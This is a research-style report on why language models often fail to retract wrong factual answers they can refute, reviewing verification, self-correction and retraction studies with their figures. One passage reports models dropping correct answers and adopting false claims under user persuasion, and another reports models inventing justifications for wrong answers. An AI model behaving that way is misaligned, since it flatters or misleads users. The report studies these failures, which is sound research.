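# Why language models that can recognise a wrong answer often fail to retract it

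## What counts as retracting an answer?

A large language model, the kind of program that writes the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, retracts an answer when it takes back what it has just said. These models make factual mistakes, which researchers call hallucinations, usually in the same fluent prose as everything else they write. Many occur because the model never learned the fact. But models also get facts wrong that they state correctly when asked directly, and they often keep writing without taking those mistakes back.

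Suppose a user asks for a politician who was born in New York City, and the model writes "Hillary Clinton". In a fresh conversation, the user asks where Hillary Clinton was born. The model answers Chicago, which is correct and rules her out. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gave an early form of this example, in which ChatGPT put Clinton at the top of a list of politicians born in New York. The question about her birthplace is a verification question because its answer decides whether the original answer was right. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state in reply to such direct questions, so named because training stores it in the model's parameters, or weights.

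In the original conversation, the model may stop after "Hillary Clinton" or go on to mention that she served as secretary of state, leaving the user with a wrong answer. It retracts the answer if it instead continues "was born in Chicago, though, so she does not fit". Models can do this, but they do it much less often than their answers to verification questions would suggest.

### How a model writes, and why it cannot erase

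A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, including its own output. The program picks one token and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Once the model has written "Hillary Clinton", every later token depends on those words. The procedure never goes back to delete them, so the model can only respond to a wrong token by writing something after it.

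*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model immediately writes the opening words of a reply and a larger model in the cloud continues from them. The larger model cannot withdraw a wrong opening, so by default it writes a one-sentence correction, marked "Correction:", and then carries on with the reply.

Two common ways of picking the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run may name a different politician.

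To compute these probabilities, the model passes each token through a series of processing stages called layers (Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state, which researchers can read and change while the model runs.

To the model, a chat is one continuous text with labels that mark whose turn it is. Developers using Anthropic's Claude submit a chat as a list of messages, each with the role of "user" or "assistant", where the assistant is the model. They can also write the beginning of the assistant's turn themselves, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that the response then continues from where the supplied text ends. An experimenter can therefore put the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton" in the model's turn, controlling which error the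 model faces and where it appears. However, the model did not write those tokens on that occasion, which matters for any claim about how models treat their own mistakes.

Prefilling has become harder to use on commercial models. Anthropic did not support it with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept it at all, according to the software vendor Agno's changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Prefilling experiments are easiest on models with publicly downloadable weights, which tend to be smaller than the leading commercial models.

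Two forms of training matter later in this report. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model example replies and adjust its weights to make it more likely to write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A standard model answers straight away, while a reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long passage of working first. In that passage it can propose Clinton, recall that she was born in Chicago and drop her, so it may have less need to retract anything in the answer itself. Standard models are disappearing from among the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers can no longer switch thinking off, which Claude Opus 5 still allowed at most effort settings. Findings about standard models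 thus describe a way of answering that some current products no longer offer.

### What is and is not a retraction

A model retracts an answer when, immediately after giving it and without being prompted to check it, the model generates a statement that the answer is wrong or does not meet the question's requirements. The statement must be in the same stretch of generated text as the answer, a condition researchers call spontaneity. It need not contain an apology or the word "wrong". If the user asked for someone born in New York City, "Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago" counts as a retraction because the added fact contradicts the requirement. This is a generous reading, since an inattentive user could miss the contradiction. The definition also covers taking back a correct answer, which is called over-retraction. For example, a model would over-retract if it took back "Donald Trump",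 who was born in Queens.

Several neighbouring behaviours look similar, and most of the research on models fixing their errors concerns one of them.

A model can retract an answer without supplying a correct one. In the reply "Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago; a better answer is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez," the first half would count as a retraction on its own. A model can also reach the right answer without acknowledging its error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered one step in a model's written reasoning, cut the text off there, and had the model continue. The model corrected the planted error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28%. These rates are for faulty steps on the way to an answer, so they do not transfer to finished answers like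 "Hillary Clinton", but they do show that counting right final answers would badly overstate how often a model retracts something.

Self-correction, the usual term for replacing a wrong answer with a right one, also demands more than retraction. To retract its answer, the model only has to reject Clinton; it doesn't need to know of a politician who fits. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) splits self-correction into two abilities, keeping right answers and turning wrong ones into right ones, and finds that prompts which improve one can harm the other. Retraction has a similar trade-off, because a model that retracts more readily may also retract right answers.

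A hedge makes an answer less confident but doesn't withdraw it. "Possibly Hillary Clinton, though I am not certain" is still an answer, and a user in a hurry will take it as one.

In a refusal, the model declines to give an answer, as in "I do not know of a politician born there." Refusals are slightly harder to distinguish from retractions when the model drafts an answer before declining. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training texts in which a model drafts an answer, asks itself a verification question, compares the two results, and may finish with "I do not have sufficient knowledge to answer this question." A model that finishes this way withholds its draft because it lacks knowledge, but does not call the draft false.

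A program can also make a model revise its answer. In a procedure built by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a model drafts a list, writes verification questions about it, answers them, and then writes a final list. In their example, the final list leaves out Clinton, whom the draft had wrongly included. The user gets a better answer, but no sentence in it retracts the mistake, and the model checked its draft only because the program required it.

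Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested a possible reason why models fail to retract written answers. They suspected that a model that could see its own false statement would tend to repeat it, so they compared versions of their checking procedure that kept the draft visible with versions that hid it. They asked Llama 65B to list people of a given profession born in a given city. Without checking, 17% of the names it listed were right. With checking, the figure was 29% when the draft was visible. When the draft was hidden, it was 36% if the model answered the verification questions together and 32% if it answered them one by one. These results fit the suspicion, but the test had only 56 questions, so the gap between 29% and 32% is too small to be reliable. In the best version, most of the gain came from dropping wrong names, from about three per list to fewer than one, though the model also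 dropped some right ones.

Finally, a model may change its answer because a user objects. The user writes "That's wrong", and the model replies "You're right, I apologise." The user made the judgement here, and the same objection can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on factual, medical and social questions and found that persuasion over several turns could lead them to adopt false claims. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant. An apology after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell its answer was wrong.

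### Why it matters that nobody asked

Spontaneous retraction matters more when users rarely ask a model to check its answer. A user who does not know where Clinton was born has little reason to ask, and data from real conversations suggest that such requests are far from routine. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who accepted the first response and moved on. Even if everyone in the first group questioned it, only about 18% of the second group did, and the true figure is probably well below that.

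In the same data, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced finished-looking work (a document, an app or a piece of code). Anthropic points out that some of those users may have checked elsewhere. The sample also left out the briefest exchanges and probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI, so the general public may well check less often than it suggests. In the Clinton case, the most likely reader would copy the name and close the window without checking.

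### Two explanations for a missing retraction

Ignorance cannot explain why the text runs on past "Hillary Clinton", because the same model answers "Chicago" when asked. That leaves two explanations.

One possibility is that the model takes its answer to be true as it writes, meaning that its hidden states at that point resemble those it has for true statements. The weights still store the fact about Chicago, but a question about New York politicians doesn't activate it, so nothing in the model's internal state marks the answer as wrong.

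The other explanation is that the model detects the error but does not acknowledge it. On this account, the hidden states mark Clinton as a bad answer, but that signal has too little influence on the next tokens, so the model ends the sentence or adds a line about her career instead of continuing with "was born in Chicago, though".

If a model's internal judgement of its answer is sound but unspoken, training the model to voice that judgement might be enough, but encouraging it to admit errors will achieve little while the judgement itself is mistaken.

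Some evidence suggests that a model can register an error without stating it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether each was correct. They read the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. A model computes each hidden state from earlier tokens only, so this one could not reflect the request for a verdict, which came later. Yet a classifier trained on these states could predict which wrong answers the model would go on to reject. It scored 0.958 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, against 0.715 for the best prediction from outward signs such as stated confidence. The model seems to form an assessment of its answer before it is asked for one, and its words convey only part of that assessment.

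This doesn't yet explain why models fail to retract wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a verdict, but a retraction has to come unasked, and a state that predicts a later verdict may not affect the text until the model is asked for one. Gemma also accepted 68% of its wrong answers when asked, in some cases no doubt because it had never learned the fact. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need to find errors that the model can demonstrably refute, read its hidden states when nobody is asking for a check, and change those states to see whether retractions follow.

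## Can models recognise their own wrong answers when asked?

Often they can, but it depends on how they are asked. A user could ask the model whether "Hillary Clinton" is a correct answer, ask where Clinton was born, or tell the model to review and improve its reply. Researchers have tried all three, with results ranging from models catching most of their false claims to models changing correct answers to wrong ones.

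### Rating an answer as true or false

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These models had been trained to predict text but not further trained as chat assistants. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to "(A)", which they called P(True).

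The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and story completion. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, which suggests that larger models improved at judging answers faster than at producing them.

P(True) worked less well as a literal probability. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was close to 50% for typical answers. Adding up to 20 worked examples of such judgements made calibration reasonably good. The examples improved the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones much less, so the model probably had much of that ability already and the examples mainly helped it express that ability.

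Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped it judge whether an answer was right. For example, a model asked five times to name the third president of the United States might answer Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. It could judge "Monroe" better when shown all five answers than when shown "Monroe" alone. The benefit was larger for short answers like this one than for long solutions.

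Models found their own answers hard to judge, and models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the line between what it accepts and rejects, or that it is overconfident about them. A model that names Clinton because she seems a plausible New Yorker may accept that answer for the same reason when it checks.

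### Rejecting a false claim in a new conversation

P(True) can sort a batch of answers, but that doesn't show that the model knows a fact that refutes any particular one. Zhang, Press and colleagues came closer in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time, so both almost always committed to an answer before writing any working. On average, ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

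The models always followed a wrong answer with a justification. When asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked in a new session whether Hale had attended Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered no and gave Bowdoin as his college. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims when questioned separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

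Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. They argue that a model cannot work out whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces "Yes" or "No", so it sometimes gets that word wrong. The word then stays in the text, and the most coherent continuation is a false justification. Their test of a different prompt partly supports this. Adding "Let's think step by step", so that the working came before the answer, prevented many errors. The models then had error rates of zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But the prompt did little to stop GPT-4 from building on the errors it still made, about 95% of which contained a false claim that it could reject separately.

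Zhang and colleagues designed their questions to provoke snowballing, so these percentages do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Only the senator questions test stored facts. Every claim counted in the 67% and 87% was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would score well. The reply about Bowdoin is stronger evidence than a bare "no" because it includes the fact that refutes the claim.

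### Asking smaller questions and hiding the draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues used the same ability to repair answers in Chain-of-Verification, the draft-and-check procedure described earlier. Their prompt includes examples of verification questions, but the model generates the questions about its own draft.

The procedure can only help if the model answers verification questions more accurately than it writes its draft. Only 17% of the names in Llama 65B's unchecked birthplace lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. Since the first figure is a share of names and the second a share of questions, the difference between them is not the share of errors the model could have caught. Still, it suggests that the model often had the information it needed to remove a wrong name from its list.

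Hiding the draft while the model answers improved results on other tasks as well as the birthplace lists. A draft that presents Clinton as a New Yorker makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace, and a prompt that contains only the question avoids this. On harder lists taken from Wikipedia categories, 15% of the names in the final version were right when the draft stayed in view and 22% when the model answered each question in a separate prompt. For biographies, a score for factual accuracy rose from 60.8 to 63.7. Both gains are modest. A model partway through a reply still has its draft in context, so its next answer about Clinton depends on what it has just written as well as on any facts it recalls.

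The wording of the question also mattered. Open questions did slightly better than yes-or-no questions on the category lists (22% of names were right, against 19%), although that test had only 55 questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with both right and wrong claims when they were put as yes-or-no questions. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" invites agreement, unlike the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

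A model may answer a verification question correctly and still not use the answer. In the biography test, the researchers added a step in which the model compared each verification answer with the draft and marked any conflict. This raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft had brought. The model already had the relevant answers before this step, but it often failed to act on conflicts until it had to look for them.

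What a model says about its own knowledge may not match how it answers the factual question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. In another example, a model said it did not know the answer when asked the question directly, then invented one when asked whether it knew. These are only single cases, but they are a reason to prefer a factual question, such as where Clinton was born, to "Are you sure?"

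### When a review makes answers worse

Much of the research on self-correction uses a more general instruction, and its results are far less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using that review, with no outside information. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. In the test closest to factual recall, the models had to answer from memory questions that require several facts. GPT-4's score stayed at 49% after one review and fell to 43% after a second, but the test had only 100 questions.

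Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to the use of an answer key to stop the correction process once the model had the right answer. With the key, GPT-4's score on those 100 questions rose from 49% to 59%. The model could sometimes correct a wrong answer when the key kept it from changing right ones.

The falling scores reported by Huang and colleagues show that review did more harm than good. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that models cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning, because a model could recognise many of its errors and still score lower if it also rejected right answers. GPT-4 got only nine of 200 maths problems wrong at first, so a review that fixed all nine would still lower its score if it also made ten of the 191 right answers wrong.

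The wording of the review instruction can make some difference. GPT-4-Turbo's score on the maths problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with one version, but only to 91.0% with another. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the program always picks the most probable token. Its evidence comes from four models and six datasets, without error bars. Huang and colleagues had already met both conditions in their tests of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, where they told the models that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". The scores still fell, so the two conditions do not seem to be enough.

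A model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it can't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 written solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first faulty step in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" halfway through. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where such errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the error or correctly reported that there was none in 53% of cases. PaLM 2 did so for about a quarter of its own solutions.

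A test of whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes used a program that cut each solution off just before the faulty step and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the program chose the step at random. PaLM 2 never had to reject its own step, because the program had already removed it.

Locating the exact wrong step is harder than saying whether an answer is wrong, but GPT-4 did only slightly better on the easier task. On four of the five puzzles, when it judged one step at a time, its verdicts on whether the final answer was wrong scored higher than calling every answer wrong, but by at most eight points out of 100. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that more recent models also had trouble finding the error in a student's maths solution, even when given a correct solution.

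### Why a birthplace is easier to check than a proof

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many of the positive results came from unfair comparisons. Some studies used answer keys. Others gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a better one for the revision, so the improvement came more from the prompt than from the review. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. The failures they list include those reported by Valmeekam and colleagues on writing plans and by Stechly and colleagues on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours.

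They make an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, and give Chain-of-Verification as an example. Someone checking a list of politicians born in New York can take one name at a time and needs only each person's birthplace. Hillary Clinton's birthplace probably appears many times in models' training data, and once a model has stated it, the model can tell whether she belongs on the list.

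Checking a proof takes much the same skill as writing one, because the model has to follow each step. Similarly, a model that drops a word while sorting a list can drop one while checking it. Models that reviewed their own graph colourings did not improve them, even though a short computer program can check a colouring by comparing each pair of linked points. A check that is simple for a program may therefore still be hard for a language model told only in general terms to look for mistakes.

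The experiments also differ in what the model sees. Huang and colleagues left the first answer in view and let the model work out what might be wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues started a new session and gave the model the exact claim to check. Their setup makes a wrong answer easier to recognise, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

A model that has just written "Hillary Clinton" falls between these cases. As in Chain-of-Verification, the model can easily recall the fact that refutes the answer, but here the answer is still in its context and nobody has pointed it to the birthplace. The good results on verification questions show that the model has the knowledge it needs, but the poor results on general review give reason to doubt that it will use that knowledge without a hint.

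### Newer measurements on factual questions

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4. They compared how often a model produces a fact with how well it judges a proposed answer. They score the judging as

V = (1 − w) × A + w × R

where w is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, A is the share of right answers that the model accepts, and R is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Counting both kinds of verdict matters because a model that accepts everything would score 0.9 if only a tenth of the proposals were wrong. Their main results set w at 0.5, where accepting everything scores no better than guessing.

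When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right answer half the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which makes V 0.84. If one person gives the model the right score for a game and another gives it a wrong one, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Letting the model reason for longer made no meaningful difference to its ability to produce scores or to judge them.

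The size of this gap depends partly on how much a model's training data covers a subject. Davidson and colleagues compared how models handled share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models were poor at both producing and judging answers on subjects with little coverage online, such as lottery numbers, and good at both on subjects with a great deal. The gap appeared on subjects with moderate coverage, so the errors a model could catch are probably concentrated among facts that appear fairly often, but not constantly, in its training data.

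A training experiment points to the same explanation. The researchers taught eight openly available models invented facts, such as that a made-up substance cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to produce the fact before they lost the ability to recognise it. So during part of its training, a model can recognise the right answer but still give a wrong one.

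Models can recognise the right answer and still fail to reject a wrong one. When researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, when commercial models were tested on pop charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model may therefore accept an out-of-date answer in a yes-or-no check even though it would give the new answer to an open question.

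The evidence of a gap on factual questions is mixed. Davidson and colleagues note that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions. The basketball figures also come from wrong answers that the researchers supplied. A model's own errors are likely to be harder to reject, as Kadavath and colleagues found. Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, which fits that pattern. An average score on supplied errors cannot show whether a model knows enough to refute the specific answer "Hillary Clinton". To test that, researchers have to ask the same model the verification question about the same answer, and keep only the errors that its reply contradicts.

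## How often do models retract answers they can refute?

The small models that researchers have tested most closely rarely retract answers they can refute. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that a model could refute when asked directly, placed each one in the model's turn, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B took back about a quarter of its wrong answers on one set of questions and a seventh on another. Two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo2 7B, took back a smaller share on both sets. These rates vary widely with the wording of the question, and they come from questions that Yang and Jia chose because models tend to get them wrong.

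### Collecting errors that a model can refute

A suitable question has to be hard to answer but easy to check. Yang and Jia named their first set, WIKIDATA, after the public database they used to check the answers. Each question asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, as in "Name a writer who was born in Oran, Algeria." They adapted the format from the questions Dhuliawala and colleagues used to test Chain-of-Verification, which asked for a list of names instead of one. Dhuliawala and colleagues had not released their questions, so Yang and Jia wrote new ones by pairing popular professions with popular cities and keeping the pairs that had a correct answer. This gave them 2,000 questions for training and 1,160 for testing.

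The second set, CELEBRITY, asks for a child of a named parent, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson." Berglund and colleagues, who devised the original version, had found that models name a celebrity's parent more easily than a parent's celebrity child. For example, a model that knows Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may fail when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Yang and Jia kept only the harder direction. Berglund and colleagues had asked each question ten times and passed the model if the expected child came up once. Because a parent may have other children, Yang and Jia listed all of each parent's children so that they could tell whether a particular answer was wrong. This set has 1,584 training questions and 800 test questions.

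To find errors, they sampled answers from each model, then separately asked the same model verification questions. The WIKIDATA questions are about the person's birthplace and profession, and the CELEBRITY questions are about the person's parents. A wrong answer stays in the test only if the model's replies conflict with the original question. For example, "Hillary Clinton" stays in if the model gives her birthplace as Chicago, but is dropped if it gives New York. Because the errors come from each model's own answers, the test differs slightly between models.

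Each item in the resulting continuation dataset pairs a question with an answer prefilled in the model's turn. The model continues from that answer, using greedy decoding by default.

The datasets also contain correct answers, because otherwise a model that retracted every answer would get a perfect score. The models gave too few correct answers of their own, so Yang and Jia added correct answers from the reference data ("gold" answers), choosing ones for which the model answered the verification questions correctly.

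### Recall, precision and the results

They score each model with two ratios:

Retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

Retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

Low recall means the model fails to retract many of its wrong answers, and low precision means many of the answers it retracts are correct. The table gives both for the three small models and for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version that Yang and Jia tested only on WIKIDATA. The counts in the last two columns are inferred here from the published ratios and dataset sizes, and they reproduce those ratios to the last printed digit.

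| Model | Questions | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers retracted (inferred) | Correct answers retracted (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 0.258 | 0.901 | 155 of 601 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 0.148 | 0.772 | 61 of 413 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 0.112 | 0.882 | 60 of 536 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 0.029 | 0.967 | 29 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Olmo2 7B | WIKIDATA | 0.132 | 0.988 | 83 of 630 | 1 |
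| Olmo2 7B | CELEBRITY | 0.015 | 0.882 | 15 of 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | WIKIDATA | 0.530 | 0.913 | 1,191 of 2,246 | 114 |

The first row shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on 1,202 WIKIDATA items, half of them wrong answers. The model retracted 155 of the 601 wrong answers, a recall of 0.258. It also retracted 17 of the 601 correct answers, so its precision was 155/172, or 0.901. It did not retract the other 446 wrong answers, even though each named a person whom the model, when asked, had placed in a different city or profession.

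Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of the wrong answers and 2.8% of the correct ones, so it was about nine times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a correct one. The gap was smaller on CELEBRITY, at 14.8% against 4.4%. Whatever triggers a retraction in this model must therefore carry some information about whether the answer is right.

All three small models retracted less on CELEBRITY. One plausible reason is that text about a person often gives their birthplace straight after their name, but gives their parents' names there less often. A model that keeps writing about "Hillary Clinton" may mention Chicago, her birthplace. Yang and Jia did not test this explanation.

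Llama 3.1 70B retracted just over half of its wrong answers, twice the share of the smaller Llama model. It also retracted about 5% of its correct answers, compared with under 3% for the smaller model, so it was more likely to retract in general and about as selective. It still failed to retract 1,055 wrong answers that it could contradict elsewhere. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from size, because the two models were tested on different errors, and a change of wording alone shifted the share of wrong answers the smaller model retracted by almost as much as the gap between the models.

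### What the judge accepts as a retraction

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the thousands of continuations. It received the question, the initial answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply gave the answer and then said that the answer did not fully meet the request. Its instructions were to use only the reply, not its own knowledge of the facts, and they included four worked examples for each question set. A reply that says only "Michael Palin." counts as no retraction.

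Yang and Jia checked 40 of the judge model's verdicts by hand for each question set and agreed with 39 on WIKIDATA and 38 on CELEBRITY. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged 6,084 continuations by Llama 3.1 8B and agreed with the first judge on about 97% of them. This agreement rules out much random error in the judging, but both models could be using the same wrong criterion for what counts as a retraction.

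The idea of retraction they share is generous. In another worked example, the model is asked for a football manager from Sydney and answers Guus Hiddink, "born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)". The judge is to count this as a retraction because Melbourne is not Sydney. A user might well read it as a defence of the answer, since the words in brackets present Melbourne as close enough. Hiddink was actually born in the Netherlands, so the model would be credited with a retraction for contradicting its answer with another error.

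Some retractions hardly look like retractions because the model just turns the name it gave into a possessive and moves on to somebody else, as in "Hillary Clinton's friend", followed by a new name. Yang and Jia call this phrasing awkward but accept that it technically counts. In the WIKIDATA training questions, about 18% of the continuations that count as retractions by Llama 3.1 8B had this form, compared with 1% of the other continuations. If the test questions have the same share, excluding these replies would lower the model's recall from 26% to about 21%.

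Judging errors matter most when retractions are rare. Qwen2.5 retracted 29 of its 1,000 wrong CELEBRITY answers. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of the replies as retractions, ten of those 29 would be false. The hand check of 40 verdicts is far too small to rule out an error rate that low. The low recall figures are still good evidence that retraction is rare, but the difference between Qwen2.5's 2.9% and Olmo2's 1.5% means little.

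### A few words in the question

The measured retraction rate depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. Yang and Jia tried three other prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with the WIKIDATA questions. The published ratios are again consistent with 601 wrong and 601 correct answers.

| How the question begins or ends | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers retracted (inferred) | Correct answers retracted (inferred) |
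|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a…" (the original) | 0.258 | 0.901 | 155 | 17 |
| "Can you name a…?" | 0.461 | 0.899 | 277 | 31 |
| "Which…? Just name one." | 0.058 | 0.921 | 35 | 3 |
| A false statement about Barack Obama, then "Name a…" | 0.473 | 0.814 | 284 | 65 |

The model has the same stored facts in all four rows, so its knowledge cannot explain the change from 35 retractions to 284. "Just name one" probably discourages the model from writing anything after the name, and if it stops there, it cannot retract the name. "Can you name" encourages a fuller reply. An ordinary user might type either request, and neither includes an instruction to check the answer.

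The last prompt opens by stating that Obama is a politician who was born in New York City. Recall rose, even though Yang and Jia added this statement to mislead the model. Perhaps the obvious error made birthplaces more prominent in what followed. But retractions of correct answers also rose, from 17 to 65, so the model was retracting both right and wrong answers more often and distinguishing between them less well.

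Randomness in the model's choice of words affects recall much less than a slight change to the prompt, which could double recall or cut it to a quarter. When Yang and Jia switched from greedy decoding to sampling and ran the test three times, recall averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and precision was 88%.

The 26% retraction rate for Llama 3.1 8B's refutable errors therefore applies to only one template. The ranking of the models may also depend on the wording. Qwen2.5's 11% and Llama's 26% come from the same wording, but Yang and Jia varied the wording only for Llama, and Qwen may respond differently to the changes. In every version, Llama did not retract more than half of these errors.

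### Precision depends on the mix of answers

A precision of 0.90 sounds as if nine in ten retractions could be trusted. That holds only when half the answers are wrong. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers retracted, and o the share of correct answers retracted, then

precision = (w × r) ÷ (w × r + (1 − w) × o)

With Llama 3.1 8B's values on WIKIDATA (r = 0.258, o = 0.028) and w at 0.5, this gives the published 0.90. Now suppose the questions were easier and the model got only one in ten wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it would retract about 26 of the 100 wrong ones and about 25 of the 900 correct ones. About half of its retractions would then be mistaken, even though its retraction rates for right and wrong answers had not changed.

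Unbalanced test sets distort precision in the other direction, by inflating it. Qwen2.5 and Olmo2 could correctly answer few of the CELEBRITY questions, so their test sets consist mostly of errors. Qwen2.5's has 1,000 wrong answers among 1,142 items. A program that retracted every answer would have a precision of 0.88 on that set but 0.50 on a balanced one. Qwen2.5's precision of 0.967 is higher than 0.88, but it is based on 30 retractions. Olmo2's precision of 0.882 is based on 17, so changing one verdict would move it by about 0.06.

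The gold answers make o, the rate of mistaken retractions, more uncertain. Yang and Jia chose gold answers that the model could confirm, so it should retract them less often than correct answers it reaches by luck. But the model did not generate the gold answers itself, and they may be less natural for it, which could make retraction more likely. The rate for a model's own correct answers could therefore be higher or lower than the datasets suggest.

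Recall is more useful here than precision because it doesn't depend on w. The number of retractions for each kind of answer would be even more useful, because readers could then calculate precision for any mix of answers.

### How firmly can the model refute its answer?

The test counts an error as refutable if the model contradicts it when asked about the person it named. One such reply is weak evidence that the model has the correct information. A model without a reliable answer for a minor novelist's birthplace might give Oran on one try and Algiers on the next, and a single reply of "Algiers" would put the error in the dataset. Asking the question several times in different words, and keeping only errors that the model contradicts every time, would give a cleaner dataset.

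This weakness is unlikely to explain the main result. Suppose a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's 601 refutable errors were included because of lucky guesses, and the model retracted none of those. It would still have retracted only 155 of the remaining 481 or so, or 32%. About three quarters of the 601 errors would have to be there because of lucky guesses for the model to have retracted every error it knew was wrong.

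The items are also not fully independent. Qwen2.5 has 1,000 wrong CELEBRITY answers, but the test split has only 800 questions, so some questions must appear more than once with different wrong answers. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B has 4,492 items for only 1,160 WIKIDATA test questions. If the model treats several answers to one question alike, the uncertainty is greater than it would be with the same number of independent items.

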